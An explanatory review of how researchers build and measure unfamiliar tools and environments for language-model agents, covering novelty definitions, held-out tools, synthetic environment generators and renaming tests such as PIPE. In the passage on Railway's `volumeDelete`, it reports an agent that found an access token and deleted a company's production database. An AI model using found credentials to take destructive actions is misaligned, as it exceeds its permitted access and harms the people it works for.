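# Building and measuring unfamiliar tools and environments for language-model agents

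## What makes a tool or an environment new to a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Such agents edit code, query databases, fill in web forms and run commands on servers. Developers can train and test them on only a small part of what they will meet in use, so researchers want to know how agents behave in unfamiliar surroundings, and in particular whether they take more care. To find out, researchers have to create unfamiliar conditions and then show that those conditions are unfamiliar. Showing this is harder than creating them, partly because "unfamiliar" can mean several things and partly because developers rarely publish what their models trained on.

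### How an agent meets a tool

An agent operates software through tool schemas, the text that tells it each tool's name, parameters and function. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a definition consists of a name, a description and a specification of the inputs. It can also include a specification of the output and "annotations", short labels that mark a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the arguments. The harness, the software around the model, extracts this text, runs the corresponding code and adds the result to what the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a developer-defined tool, only the schema and the returned result. The agent's environment is everything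 it acts on in this way, including files, databases, web pages and the rules by which they respond.

An agent using a given tool can therefore respond only to the text it reads before a call and the result it reads afterwards, and it supplies the rest from training.

That training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code, which includes manuals, forum threads and scripts about many kinds of tools. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material, which for agents often includes tool use. The developer may have the model imitate recorded examples of good work (supervised fine-tuning) or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the behaviour that earns a reward (reinforcement learning). Anthropic publishes schemas for a handful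 of common tools, including a command shell and a text editor, and reports that it optimized its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with those schemas. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. So a model may have read a lot about a tool it has never called, and may have been trained to use a tool that no public page describes.

### Novelty as a relation

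Code editing provides the clearest everyday evidence that a tool's novelty depends on the agent. OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic trains its models to give an exact string and its replacement, so each format is familiar to one family of models and unfamiliar to the other. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz, two engineers at the AI code editor company Cursor, explain that either model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and produces more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it had in training. Heule and Katz publish no figures for the extra reasoning or mistakes.

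Training can make an unchanged tool less familiar to a model. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 handled the edit tool of a coding harness called Pi worse than older Claude models had. In the failing calls he inspected, the edit itself was correct, but the model had added fields that are not in the schema, so Pi rejected the call. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when he continued one user's long session, but never on a fresh one-line request. Anthropic does not disclose how it post-trains its models, but he guesses that it now does so in Claude Code, its own harness, or in something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler schema, and its software silently discards extra fields, so training would never have penalized them. Pi's nested schema is also awkward to write, but that alone would not explain why older models handled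 it better.

Researchers who worked on other kinds of agents had already put the relation into a formula. In 2021 Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, started from a record E of every state of the world that an agent has experienced, and a function D that measures how much two states differ for the purposes of a given task. A state w′ is novel to that agent when

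min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over every w in E,

which means that even the closest past experience differs from the new state by more than a threshold δ. Another agent brings another E, and another task brings another D. No property of w′ on its own makes it novel.

Their worked example is CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took a near-optimal agent that plans with fixed assumptions about the physics, then changed the physics. To their surprise, reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length did not hurt the agent's performance at all. A sideways force on the cart did hurt it, and a stronger force hurt it more, because the force changes which push is the right one. Langley (2019) makes the same point in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* with a robot that collects objects. Changing the colour of the landscape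 may have no effect on the robot's work.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language-model agents that work through a command line. They count a change as novel only if it breaks an assumption on which a successful strategy relied. If new files can't be created in a directory, that matters to an agent that planned to save its work there, but it may not matter to an agent with a different plan. The same set of changes can still be used to test different models. Singh and colleagues derived their changes from the runs of GPT-5.5 alone, and the models they tested encountered the changed component in more than 90% of runs.

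These accounts differ on whether a harmless change counts as a novelty. Langley defines his problem by changes that degrade performance, and Singh and colleagues include a failed strategy in their definition. Boult and colleagues measure difference from past experience with D, and measure harm separately with regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. This separation is useful for studying caution because an agent might hesitate over a tool's strange name even though the tool works exactly as before. A definition that requires harm would exclude that case. Novelty here therefore means how little an agent's training prepared it for a tool or environment, whether or not the agent fails.

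How prepared a model is for a tool depends on how it was trained as well as on what it has read. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in one artificial setting by two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they then gave the tools random names, the fine-tuned version lost more accuracy and made more invalid calls than the reinforcement-learning version. Both versions had the same starting model and setting, so the difference came from the training method.

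### Names, behaviour and training data

When researchers call a tool new, they may mean that its names and formats are unfamiliar, that its behaviour is unfamiliar, or that it was absent from the training data. People often conflate these three properties, which often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

When a Claude model has to edit a file by writing a patch, only the form of the call is unfamiliar. Changing a file is ordinary, and the training data probably includes patches, since public code repositories and mailing lists are full of them.

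A tool's behaviour can change while everything else about it stays the same. In one of their tests, Lv and colleagues trained a model with a tool that multiplies a value by 0.5, then redefined the tool to multiply by 0.1 without changing its interface. Every language model has seen examples of multiplication by 0.1, but training had not prepared this model for the combination of that name with that rule.

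Absence from the training data alone is weak evidence that a tool or environment will be unfamiliar to an agent. Suppose a company writes a new tool called `get_invoice_status(invoice_id)` for its private accounting system. No model has trained on it, but it looks and works like thousands of others. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use involves tools that developers define for their own applications, so agents presumably work with tools like this all the time.

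Boult and colleagues name two of the mismatches between changes in the world and changes in what an agent observes. A "faux novelty" is an unfamiliar observation of a world that has not changed, and a renamed tool is roughly an example. An "imperceptible novelty" is a change in the world that leaves the observation familiar, so the agent cannot react to the change directly.

### One tool in five versions

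The example used from here on to illustrate these distinctions is a customer database with a tool called `delete_record(id)`. The tool's description reads: "Deletes the record with this id. A deleted record can be restored for 30 days." The code matches the description. An experimenter can produce four variants.

| Version | What the agent reads | What a call does | Novelty supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
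| Original | `delete_record(id)` and its description | Removes the record, restorable for 30 days | None intended |
| Renamed | `tool_2c9f(x)` and the same description | The same | Unfamiliar names |
| Unlabelled | `tool_2c9f(x)` and no description | The same | Unfamiliar names, plus missing information |
| Altered | `delete_record(id)` and the old description | Erases the record at once, for good | Unfamiliar behaviour |
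| Invented | `sink_record(id)` and a full description | Lowers the record one level whenever someone reads another record; at level ten it vanishes | Unfamiliar names and behaviour, and a tool absent from the training data |

We assume the original tool is familiar because its name is conventional and its behaviour is common, but nobody outside the model's developer can check how often such a tool appeared in training.

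The renamed version corresponds to a test by Lv and colleagues, who replaced meaningful names with random identifiers and left the documentation in place. An agent that reads the documentation still has all the information it had before. The string `tool_2c9f` is probably absent from the training data, but the operation it names may be common there, so calling a tool "absent" is ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean its name or its operation.

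Without the description, the agent no longer knows that the tool deletes anything. If it pauses, it may be responding sensibly to not knowing what the tool does, and it would have the same reason to pause before using a familiar tool with an equally uninformative label.

The altered version keeps the original description, so the agent has no cue to take extra care before its first call. It will notice the change only if it tries the tool on a spare record or checks afterwards whether the record can be restored. The experimenter can instead rewrite the description to match the new behaviour, as Lv and colleagues did with their multiplier. That variant tests whether the agent reads the new description or falls back on habit.

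The invented version has all three kinds of novelty at once, but it is less unfamiliar than it looks. Many computer systems keep a cache, a store of recently used items that removes whatever has gone unread the longest. Text about caches covers most of the idea behind `sink_record`, so a model trained on such text has already been exposed to it.

A similar case to the altered version occurred in real software. Railway, a cloud hosting company, let customers delete a storage volume either through its dashboard or with a command called `volumeDelete`. As Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog, the dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the command destroyed them immediately. In the spring of 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found an access token on a developer's machine and used the command to delete the production database of a company called PocketOS, which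 Railway later recovered. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent as saying afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy and had not read the documentation. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee quotes the documentation's warning that the command deletes a volume permanently. Railway then changed `volumeDelete` to keep volumes for 48 hours without renaming it, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A model that learned the old behaviour in training will now wrongly expect the command to destroy a volume immediately, which is a safer error than expecting a destroyed volume to be recoverable.

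### From an unobservable property to a usable one

To operationalize a property is to replace it, in a study, with something one can build or measure. Langley asks researchers to do this before they test hypotheses about which changes are hardest for agents, by naming an explicit task on which performance can rise or fall. Novelty must also be operationalized, because nobody can observe what training prepared an agent for. In the framework of Boult and colleagues, only an oracle with access to the agent's whole experience and to the right measure of difference could determine that a state is truly novel. A researcher who studies a commercial language model has neither. The training data is usually secret, and even a full copy would not show how well a million pages about databases prepare a model to use `delete_record`.

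Researchers therefore work with substitutes. Some create novelty by renaming a tool, keeping it out of a training set, inventing a new one, or changing the underlying environment. Others compute a familiarity estimate, a number meant to measure how closely the training data resembled a given input. Each substitute leaves some uncertainty about what the model has seen before. Lv and colleagues, for example, knew which tools their models had practised with during fine-tuning because they controlled that stage, but they did not control the extensive earlier training of the Qwen model they started from.

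A study of caution has to establish how familiar a tool is independently, before looking at what the agent does. Researchers can observe caution directly, such as when an agent inspects a record before deleting it, asks for confirmation, picks a reversible step or declines to act, but they can't observe familiarity this way. If they took hesitation as the sign that a tool was unfamiliar, the claim that agents grow more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings could never turn out false. Suppose an agent looks up the record first in 30% of runs with the original tool and in 60% with the renamed one. The call has the same effect and the agent has the same information in both versions, so the new names are a reasonable candidate for the cause. The same figures would be much harder to interpret for the unlabelled version, because removing the labels also removes information.

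The harness can also produce caution that does not come from the model. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the example of an agent that tries to call `delete_file`, which prompts the user's software to show a dialog listing what will be deleted. An annotation that marks the tool as destructive can trigger that dialog, and the protocol treats a tool with no annotations as potentially destructive by default. The annotations are only hints and may not match what the tool does. An experimenter who strips the labels from a tool marked as harmless to make it unfamiliar may therefore see more confirmation dialogs, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Such an experiment has to log the model's own calls and questions separately from the prompts that the harness adds.

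## How can tools be held out or invented so that an agent has not met them?

A researcher can keep existing tools out of an agent's training, use tools that appear after training ends, or invent new ones. Each approach guarantees that something in the test was absent from some body of training data. How useful that guarantee is depends on what the test tools still share with tools the agent knows.

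### Holding out existing tools

Researchers who train an agent themselves can choose what to leave out of its training. A well-known early example is ToolLLM, a 2023 project that covered more than 16,000 real-world APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. As Qi, Ma and colleagues recount in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), ToolLLM's developers had ChatGPT write instructions and worked examples for these APIs and fine-tuned open models on them. The APIs were grouped into categories such as finance and weather, so the developers could test the models on three increasingly unfamiliar kinds of task: new instructions for tools in the training set, new tools from the same categories, and tools from categories not in the training set. They also tested the models on an API collection that had no overlap with their own.

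For an agent fine-tuned on the customer database with `delete_record`, these splits, and a split by release date, would work as follows.

| Split | Example of a test | Absent from the training data | Possibly still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, seen tool | "Remove the duplicate customers", using `delete_record` | The request and its solution | The tool's name, schema and behaviour |
| Unseen tool, seen category | `merge_customers` in another customer database | The tool | The vocabulary and routines of customer databases |
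| Unseen category | `cancel_shipment` in a delivery system | The tool and its subject area | The operation (removing something by its id) |
| Disjoint API set | Functions from a separate collection | Every API in the test | Operations and programming conventions |
| Released after the cutoff | A database tool first published last month | Text about that tool | Predecessors, competitors and conventions |

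Suppose the agent learned in fine-tuning to look up a record before deleting it. If it also looks up a shipment before cancelling it, the habit may have carried over because both tools remove something by its id. Splitting tools by category holds out a subject, such as shipments, but not the operations that its tools share with those used in training.

*Toolcompass* (2026) studies how agents try out tools they have not trained on. It defines its test tools as tools from held-out domains that do not appear in the training set, but they may perform the same functions as training tools. The paper also reports that after standard reinforcement learning, a model's internal representations of tool calls cluster mainly by domain, for example by application, and much less by what the tools do. A familiar operation in a new application may therefore be less familiar to the model than it seems to the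 researcher.

All of these splits except the last determine only what a model sees during the stage of training that the researcher controls. ToolLLM's APIs, for example, were real services with documentation, and the underlying models may well have read some of it in pretraining.

Holding tools out gives researchers a control they lack with commercial models. They can train two copies of a model, each on a different half of the tools, and test both copies on all of them. Every tool is then familiar to one copy and held out from the other, so if the copies differ in how cautiously they use a tool, the difference can't come from the tool's wording or from the damage it could do.

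### Choosing tools by date

Outsiders who can't control a commercial model's training data can still test the model on material newer than it is. *Vibenix* (2026) does this for software packaging, with tasks built from changes that programmers made to public code from August 2025 on. The models' stated knowledge cutoffs were all earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but its post-training data ran to July 2025. Anthropic was the only provider to publish a cutoff for post-training data. OpenAI released its models in the test between 5 and 7 August, so the first tasks were up to a week older than those models. The researchers accepted the overlap because fine-tuning data was unlikely to change in a relevant way in the last week before release.

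The post-training cutoff matters more for agents, because they get much of their practice with tools in post-training. It can be many months later than the pretraining cutoff. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, the pretraining data of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026. The review also found stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which left only a few months of usable material by the autumn. Each new model shortens this window again, and stated cutoffs may also be incomplete.

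Test material must also be dated carefully. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests agents on biomedical papers that became public after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among its eight models. It dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and dropped 95 candidates because preprints had come out earlier. It rejected the simpler option of telling a model to ignore what it had learned after a certain date, because models go on using the later knowledge.

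A date split for tools would need the same search for earlier appearances, such as beta versions, public code under a working title, or a predecessor under another name. Even if the search finds none, the date rules out only text about that tool, not text about similar ones, and a customer database released last week very probably deletes records much as older ones do. Dates are more useful for finding behaviour changes under old names, such as Railway's change to `volumeDelete`, which no model trained before the spring of 2026 can have learned.

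### Generating functions at test time

Researchers can avoid relying on dates by creating the tools during the test. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) did this with a program called FuncBenchGen. It starts from a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a function, and an arrow from one function to another means that the second can use the first one's output.

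The researcher sets the number of required functions, the length of the longest chain of arrows (the depth) and the number of irrelevant functions. FuncBenchGen builds a chain of that depth ending in the target, attaches the remaining required functions to it, and adds the irrelevant ones. Some of these distractors connect to the required functions by accepting their output, and others have no connection to them. Every function then gets a random name, and every variable gets a random type, a subtype and a three-digit value. The agent receives the function schemas, the starting values and the name of the variable it has to find, but not the graph.

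A small case with four functions shows how this works. The agent knows that `mopa` is 731 and has to find `qeno`.

| Function | Takes | Produces | Role (hidden from the agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `func_bax` | `mopa` | type dov, subtype pim | Required |
| `func_lir` | `mopa` | type sef, subtype wub | Required |
| `func_tuz` | dov/pim and sef/wub | `qeno` | Required (target) |
| `func_cof` | dov/pim | type sef, subtype nal | Connected distractor |

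The agent has to work backwards from the target. Only `func_tuz` produces `qeno`, and it needs two values that the agent doesn't have yet. So the agent calls `func_bax(731)` to get 204 and `func_lir(731)` to get 588, then calls `func_tuz(204, 588)`, which returns the right answer, 419. A careless agent may instead call `func_cof(204)`, get 350, notice that its type is sef and pass it to `func_tuz`. FuncBenchGen returns random wrong outputs for wrong inputs, so `func_tuz(204, 350)` returns some other number, say 962, without an error message, and the agent fails by reporting it.

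Maekawa and colleagues linked functions by type because linking them by variable name made the problem too easy. They tested seven models with 5, 10 or 20 required functions and up to 40 distractors, and allowed at most twice as many calls as the task needed. With five required functions, GPT-5 succeeded in 72.5% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46.5% and GPT-4.1 in 12.0%. With twenty, the rates fell to 15.0%, 6.0% and 0.2%. Success also depended on depth. With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when all the others fed directly into the target, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had four to eight links. Connected distractors lowered success the most, while GPT-5 did slightly better with unconnected distractors than with none.

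Judging by the errors, the models seem to have failed mainly because they lost track of which values they had, and rarely because they misread the unfamiliar schemas. In every model, about two thirds or more of the faulty calls used a value that the agent had not yet obtained, and nearly all the rest used a wrong value. Calls with the wrong number of inputs never made up more than 0.9%, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro called a function that didn't exist. When each function's reply also listed all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks with connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The experiment has no version with meaningful names, so it doesn't show how much the random names affected the scores. All seven models date from 2025.

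A model cannot have seen the particular functions and values of such a test in training, but it could have seen the kind of puzzle, since spreadsheets and software build tools also work out which step has to come first. FuncBenchGen's code is public, so a later model could practise on thousands of other graphs generated by the same program.

Also, the worst that can happen when an agent misuses one of these functions is that it gets a wrong number. A researcher who wants to study caution would have to add functions with other consequences, such as one whose description warns that it erases a value the agent may still need.

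### Four larger generators

FuncBenchGen's functions have no meaning outside the puzzle. Four other generators produce tools that resemble usable software, mostly for training agents. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) introduced RandomWorld. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) described the largest collection of the four. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Agent World Model, and *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) introduced SynthAPI.

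| Generator | Output | Starting material | What answers a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomWorld | 550 tools, 12,000 training tasks | 73 data types, such as month names and prices | Random values of the right type |
| SynthTools | 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments | 100 fields, such as healthcare and finance | A language model |
| Agent World Model | 35,062 tools in 1,000 environments | 100 popular domain names | Code and a database |
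| SynthAPI | 10,472 tools in 64 apps, 458,752 tasks | 8 kinds of app, such as shopping and music | Code and a database |

RandomWorld is the closest to FuncBenchGen. It draws input and output types at random, say a film title and a year, and asks GPT-4o for a name and description of a tool that would turn one into the other. The tool returns a random year and stores it, so the same title gets the same year next time.

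The other three leave more to the language model. In SynthTools, the model divides a field into subfields, the subfields into tasks, and the tasks into tools with parameters, error messages and output formats. In Agent World Model, the model proposes a scenario, such as an online shop, and ten tasks a user might want done there, then writes a database and tools that make those tasks possible. SynthAPI nearly reverses this order, with the model first writing whole apps, which have a median of 144 tools, and then deriving the tasks.

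### What carries over to unseen tools

Two of the teams held out some of the tools or apps they had made, and their models did much better on these after training. Sullivan and colleagues tested on 276 tasks built from 75 tools they had kept out of training. A small Qwen model solved 11% of these tasks before training, 54% after reinforcement learning and 71% after supervised fine-tuning. Szot and colleagues held out four whole apps. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 1.5% of the tasks in those apps before training and 63% after training on 32,768 tasks from the other apps.

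The agent improved on the held-out apps without training on them, which shows that an unseen app can still be familiar. Training on sixty apps from one generator prepares an agent well for the next, because they share a coding style, an approach to databases and a way of phrasing tasks. SynthAPI's apps also share a set of commands for listing apps and looking up documentation, and learning to use those commands may account for part of the gain.

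Gains were smaller and less consistent on tools from other sources. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised a Llama model's score on the held-out RandomWorld tools from 48% to 86%. But it lowered the model's score on the easier half of ToolQA, a benchmark with twelve tools from another source, from 24% to 9%, a decline that the held-out score didn't reflect. Reinforcement learning on the same data didn't cause that loss. Castellani and colleagues found gains for all three of their model sizes on three outside benchmarks. Their 4-billion-parameter model went from 43% to 54% on the part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that uses working real-world APIs.

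These gains are good news for training agents, but they are also weak evidence that the invented tools resemble real ones, because practice on invented tools helps most with real ones when the two are alike. Part of the benefit may instead come from general skills, such as reading a schema carefully.

The Berkeley leaderboard's hallucination category tests whether a model avoids calling tools merely because they are available. After Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in Agent World Model, its score in this category fell from 76.4 to 70.8, although its overall score rose from 53.8 to 65.9. The 14-billion-parameter model's score in the category didn't fall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the drop came from their reward for correctly formatted calls, which always encouraged tool use and penalized refusals. If an agent trained on invented tools later calls unfamiliar ones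 too readily, the training reward is one possible reason.

### Which kinds of diversity mattered

Sullivan and colleagues found that the variety of training tools made little difference to the Qwen model's score on held-out tools. When they cut the number of training tools by three quarters but generated just as many tasks, its score fell only from 53.6% to 52.9%. When they kept all the tools and cut the tasks by three quarters, it fell to 34.8%.

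The experiments with SynthAPI are much larger and suggest that the answer depends on scale. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models of four sizes while varying the number of apps (A), tasks per app (T), starting databases per task (S) and batches of data in each database (D), most of it irrelevant to the task. With a budget of 64 to 512 tasks, it was best to spread them over only 8 apps. From 4,096 tasks on, 64 apps were clearly best. Extra starting databases also paid off only at larger budgets. The researchers summed this up in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score from the make-up of its training data:

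score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and c₀, c₁, b₀, b₁ and ν are constants fitted to the results. The score combines results on the held-out apps and on AppWorld, an independent benchmark of everyday apps, and runs from 0 for the untrained model to 1 for the best result observed. The first factor sets a ceiling on the score, and the second describes how quickly the score approaches that ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows. Szot and colleagues fitted the law to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of the largest quarter, which took up to 16 times as much computation. The law's average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks.

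Apps, databases and distractor data enter the law only as a product, so doubling any one of them has the same predicted effect, and the law doesn't show that new tools in particular raise the ceiling. A new app also brings a new database design, whereas a new RandomWorld tool only recombines the same 73 types. That difference may be one reason Sullivan and colleagues saw so little benefit from more tools. The benefit of a more varied mixture also shrank as models grew. With the number of tasks fixed at 32,768, the more varied mixture beat a less varied one on AppWorld's harder tasks by 6.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.3 points for the 27-billion-parameter one.

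Wang and colleagues found that training a small model on only 10 of their environments made it much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it overfit to those 10. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought more.

### Whether an invented tool is a novel one

A language model that invents a tool draws on the same kind of text from which the tested agent learned about tools. Castellani and colleagues report that when they simply asked ChatGPT-5 Pro for tools, it often produced trivial ones such as `robotics.create_task` and `docs.delete`. Both follow the create, read, update and delete (CRUD) pattern, which underlies most software that stores records. An agent familiar with this pattern already has most of the knowledge it needs to use either tool, whatever the subject.

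Asking for more detail makes the tools richer but not necessarily less familiar. One of Castellani and colleagues' featured examples is a calculator that prices options with the Black–Scholes model, which their system reached by way of financial trading and options strategies. Although the schema is new, the formula has been in finance textbooks for decades.

Some generators deliberately favor realistic, familiar tools and environments, which helps with training but makes them less novel. Wang and colleagues used a language model to select scenarios built around CRUD operations because they wanted environments with a database that changes. Sullivan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each proposed tool for plausibility and realism on a scale from 1 to 5, and discarded everything below 4. That removed about 89% of the candidates, probably including the tools that would have surprised a language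 model most. *Agent-World* (2026) took the themes of its 1,978 environments from real tool servers, tool documentation and product specifications, and filled the databases with material from the web.

The usual evidence of diversity doesn't show that tools are new to an agent either, because tools can all differ from one another while each closely resembles one in public code. Castellani and colleagues compared their tools with one another and found that only 9% exceeded their threshold for similarity. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions across their environments and almost no overlap in tool names. To claim novelty, researchers also need to compare their tools with existing software and make at least some allowance for the synthetic tools on which developers may have trained the agent.

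A researcher who needs unfamiliar behaviour can choose the rule before a language model writes the tool. Under the rule of `sink_record`, for example, reading one record pushes another towards deletion. This breaks the CRUD pattern, in which reading changes nothing. A researcher could draw such side effects at random, as FuncBenchGen does with its graph, and then have a language model write the code and the description. The researcher would still have to check that the model had not replaced the odd rule with a more normal one.

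### Code or a language model behind the tool

The odd rule also has to hold during the test. If code and a database implement `sink_record`, a record vanishes at level ten in every run. If a language model simulates the tool, as in SynthTools, it has to keep count from a written description of the current state, and it guesses wherever the specification has a gap. Castellani and colleagues argue that simulation is worth this risk because requiring code would limit a generator to simpler tools.

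In a manual check of 200 simulated responses, 94% were correct. A language-model judge then assessed many more, and the paper gives their overall accuracy as 86% in one place and 94% in another. In 58% of the mistakes, the simulator returned a false error in reply to a valid call. Unclear specifications were a main cause, and the researchers dropped the tools that failed most often. For training, a false error is the less harmful kind of mistake, since the system can generate the response again. In a study of caution, however, a false error may lead the agent to start checking everything twice, and the researcher would wrongly attribute this to the unfamiliar tool.

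Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training one set of models in their code-based environments and another on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. The models trained in the code-based environments had higher overall scores on all three benchmarks and at all three model sizes, by half a point to 13 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the consistent behaviour of these environments gives models a more stable signal to learn from.

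Their other results suggest that the gap may owe more to better grading than to more consistent tools. In the code-based environments, a program compared the database before and after each attempt, and a language model used the comparison to decide the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the program, so that the language model judged from the transcript alone, much of the advantage disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard, for example, dropped from 65.9 to 55.5, close to the 52.5 of the model trained in simulation. A simulated environment has no database to inspect, so the models trained there presumably had the weaker reward as well.

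Generated code also has bugs. Two language-model judges reviewed the same 100 Agent World Model environments, and one found bugs in 74% of them while the other found bugs in 83%. These bugs made between 11% and 14% of the tasks impossible. But a researcher can usually reproduce a bug in code by repeating the same calls from the same starting database, and can then fix it or discard the task before testing any agent.

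## What happens when familiar tools are renamed?

A researcher who renames a familiar tool leaves its code and description alone, whereas an invented tool differs from familiar ones in almost every way. If the agent does worse after the renaming, its earlier success depended at least partly on the old name.

Researchers have tested several changes of this kind, along with one that only looks similar. In the customer database, they would look like this.

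| Change | What the agent reads | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `remove_record(id)` and the original description | The behaviour and the meaning of the name |
| Added noise | `delete_the_record(id)` and the original description | The behaviour and most of the name |
| Meaningless symbol | `tool_2c9f(id)` and the original description | The behaviour |
| Parameter key | The original tool, but calls must list their inputs under `arguments` instead of `args` | The behaviour and the name |
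| Familiar name, new meaning | `delete_record(id)` with a description of some other function, next to a new tool, `remove_record(id)`, that deletes records | Only the name |

Synonyms, noise, symbols and new parameter keys are surface changes that leave the tool working as before, while giving a familiar name a new meaning changes what the tool with that name does. In every row, the descriptions contain all the information the agent needs. Removing the descriptions as well would be a different test, because the agent would have to learn by trial.

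Such tests go back at least to 2024, when Ye and colleagues published RoTBench, a benchmark that measures how well models use tools at several levels of noise.

### How PIPE renames an interface

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, introduced a broader test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). It examines what a model learns from supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's recorded runs in an environment. The fine-tuned model usually scores higher in that environment, but the score alone can't show whether it has learned what each action does or only which strings to write in which situations.

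PIPE places a layer of software between the agent and the environment. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has two actions, `search` and `click`. One version of the test works as follows:

1. The layer replaces `click` with `press` in everything the agent reads.
2. If the agent writes `press[xx-large]`, the layer translates this to `click[xx-large]` and passes it to the shop.
3. If the agent writes `click[xx-large]`, the layer rejects the call and tells the agent to use `press` instead.

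The shop, the tasks and the scoring don't change. Every environment gets one version with synonyms, which several reviewers checked for equivalent meaning, and one with meaningless symbols, usually `z1`, `z2` and so on. For an agent π, an environment E and its renamed version E′, the score difference is

gap(π, E) = Score(π, E) − Score(π, E′).

This is an example of an adaptation gap, which is the success rate in an original environment minus the success rate in a changed one. Gu and colleagues average the scores of the two renamed versions before subtracting, and they report their results with the opposite sign, so a loss appears as a negative number.

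Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from another benchmark, AgentGym. The tasks include shopping, housework in a text-based home, database queries, science experiments and word games. Other teams had already fine-tuned four of the models tested, three versions of AgentLM and one called Agent-FLAN, on runs from AgentBench. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on runs from AgentGym and tested each one before and after. They also tested three OpenAI models without fine-tuning them.

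The renaming sometimes changed less or more than the design suggests. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, the text-based home, it changed only the labels that introduce the agent's thoughts and actions, and the household actions kept their names. In TextCraft, a crafting game, it also replaced ordinary words in the instructions, which removed some information. With symbols, the agent read that it could "look-up the game z2 by z2", where `z2` stood for "inventory". GPT-5 mini's score fell only from 95 to 94 with symbols, but the smallest open model, Gemma3-4B, fell from 42 to 24 before any fine-tuning.

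### Large drops after fine-tuning

The largest losses occurred in AgentBench's version of WebShop, where the score reflects how well the chosen product fits the request. The synonyms there were `query` and `select`.

| Model | Fine-tuned on AgentBench runs | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | Yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
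| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Unknown | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Unknown | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Unknown | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

AgentLM-14b scored highest with the original names but lost nearly all of that score when two words changed. Its average gap was 57.44 points.

The AgentGym results give a fairer comparison because they cover the same models before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over all ten environments and both kinds of renaming, the four open models' scores fell by about 2 points before fine-tuning and about 8 points after it. The fine-tuned models still kept some of their gains under the new names. In AgentGym's WebShop, for instance, Qwen3-8B scored 11 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 86 with the original names and 80 and 85 with the two kinds of new names.

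Much of the loss came from agents that kept using the old names. In one example from Gu and colleagues, an agent wrote `click` again after the layer had rejected it and given `press` as the replacement. In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with 26 actions, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B used a withdrawn name about 13 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 14 times when they were symbols. Before fine-tuning, it had done so less than once every six tasks.

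In ALFWorld, WebShop and a third AgentGym environment, all four fine-tuned models reverted to the old tool names more often when the new names were synonyms than when they were symbols, perhaps because a word like `press` is more closely associated with `click` than a symbol like `z2` is. The pattern was reversed in SciWorld. Experimenters therefore can't assume that synonyms are a milder change than symbols.

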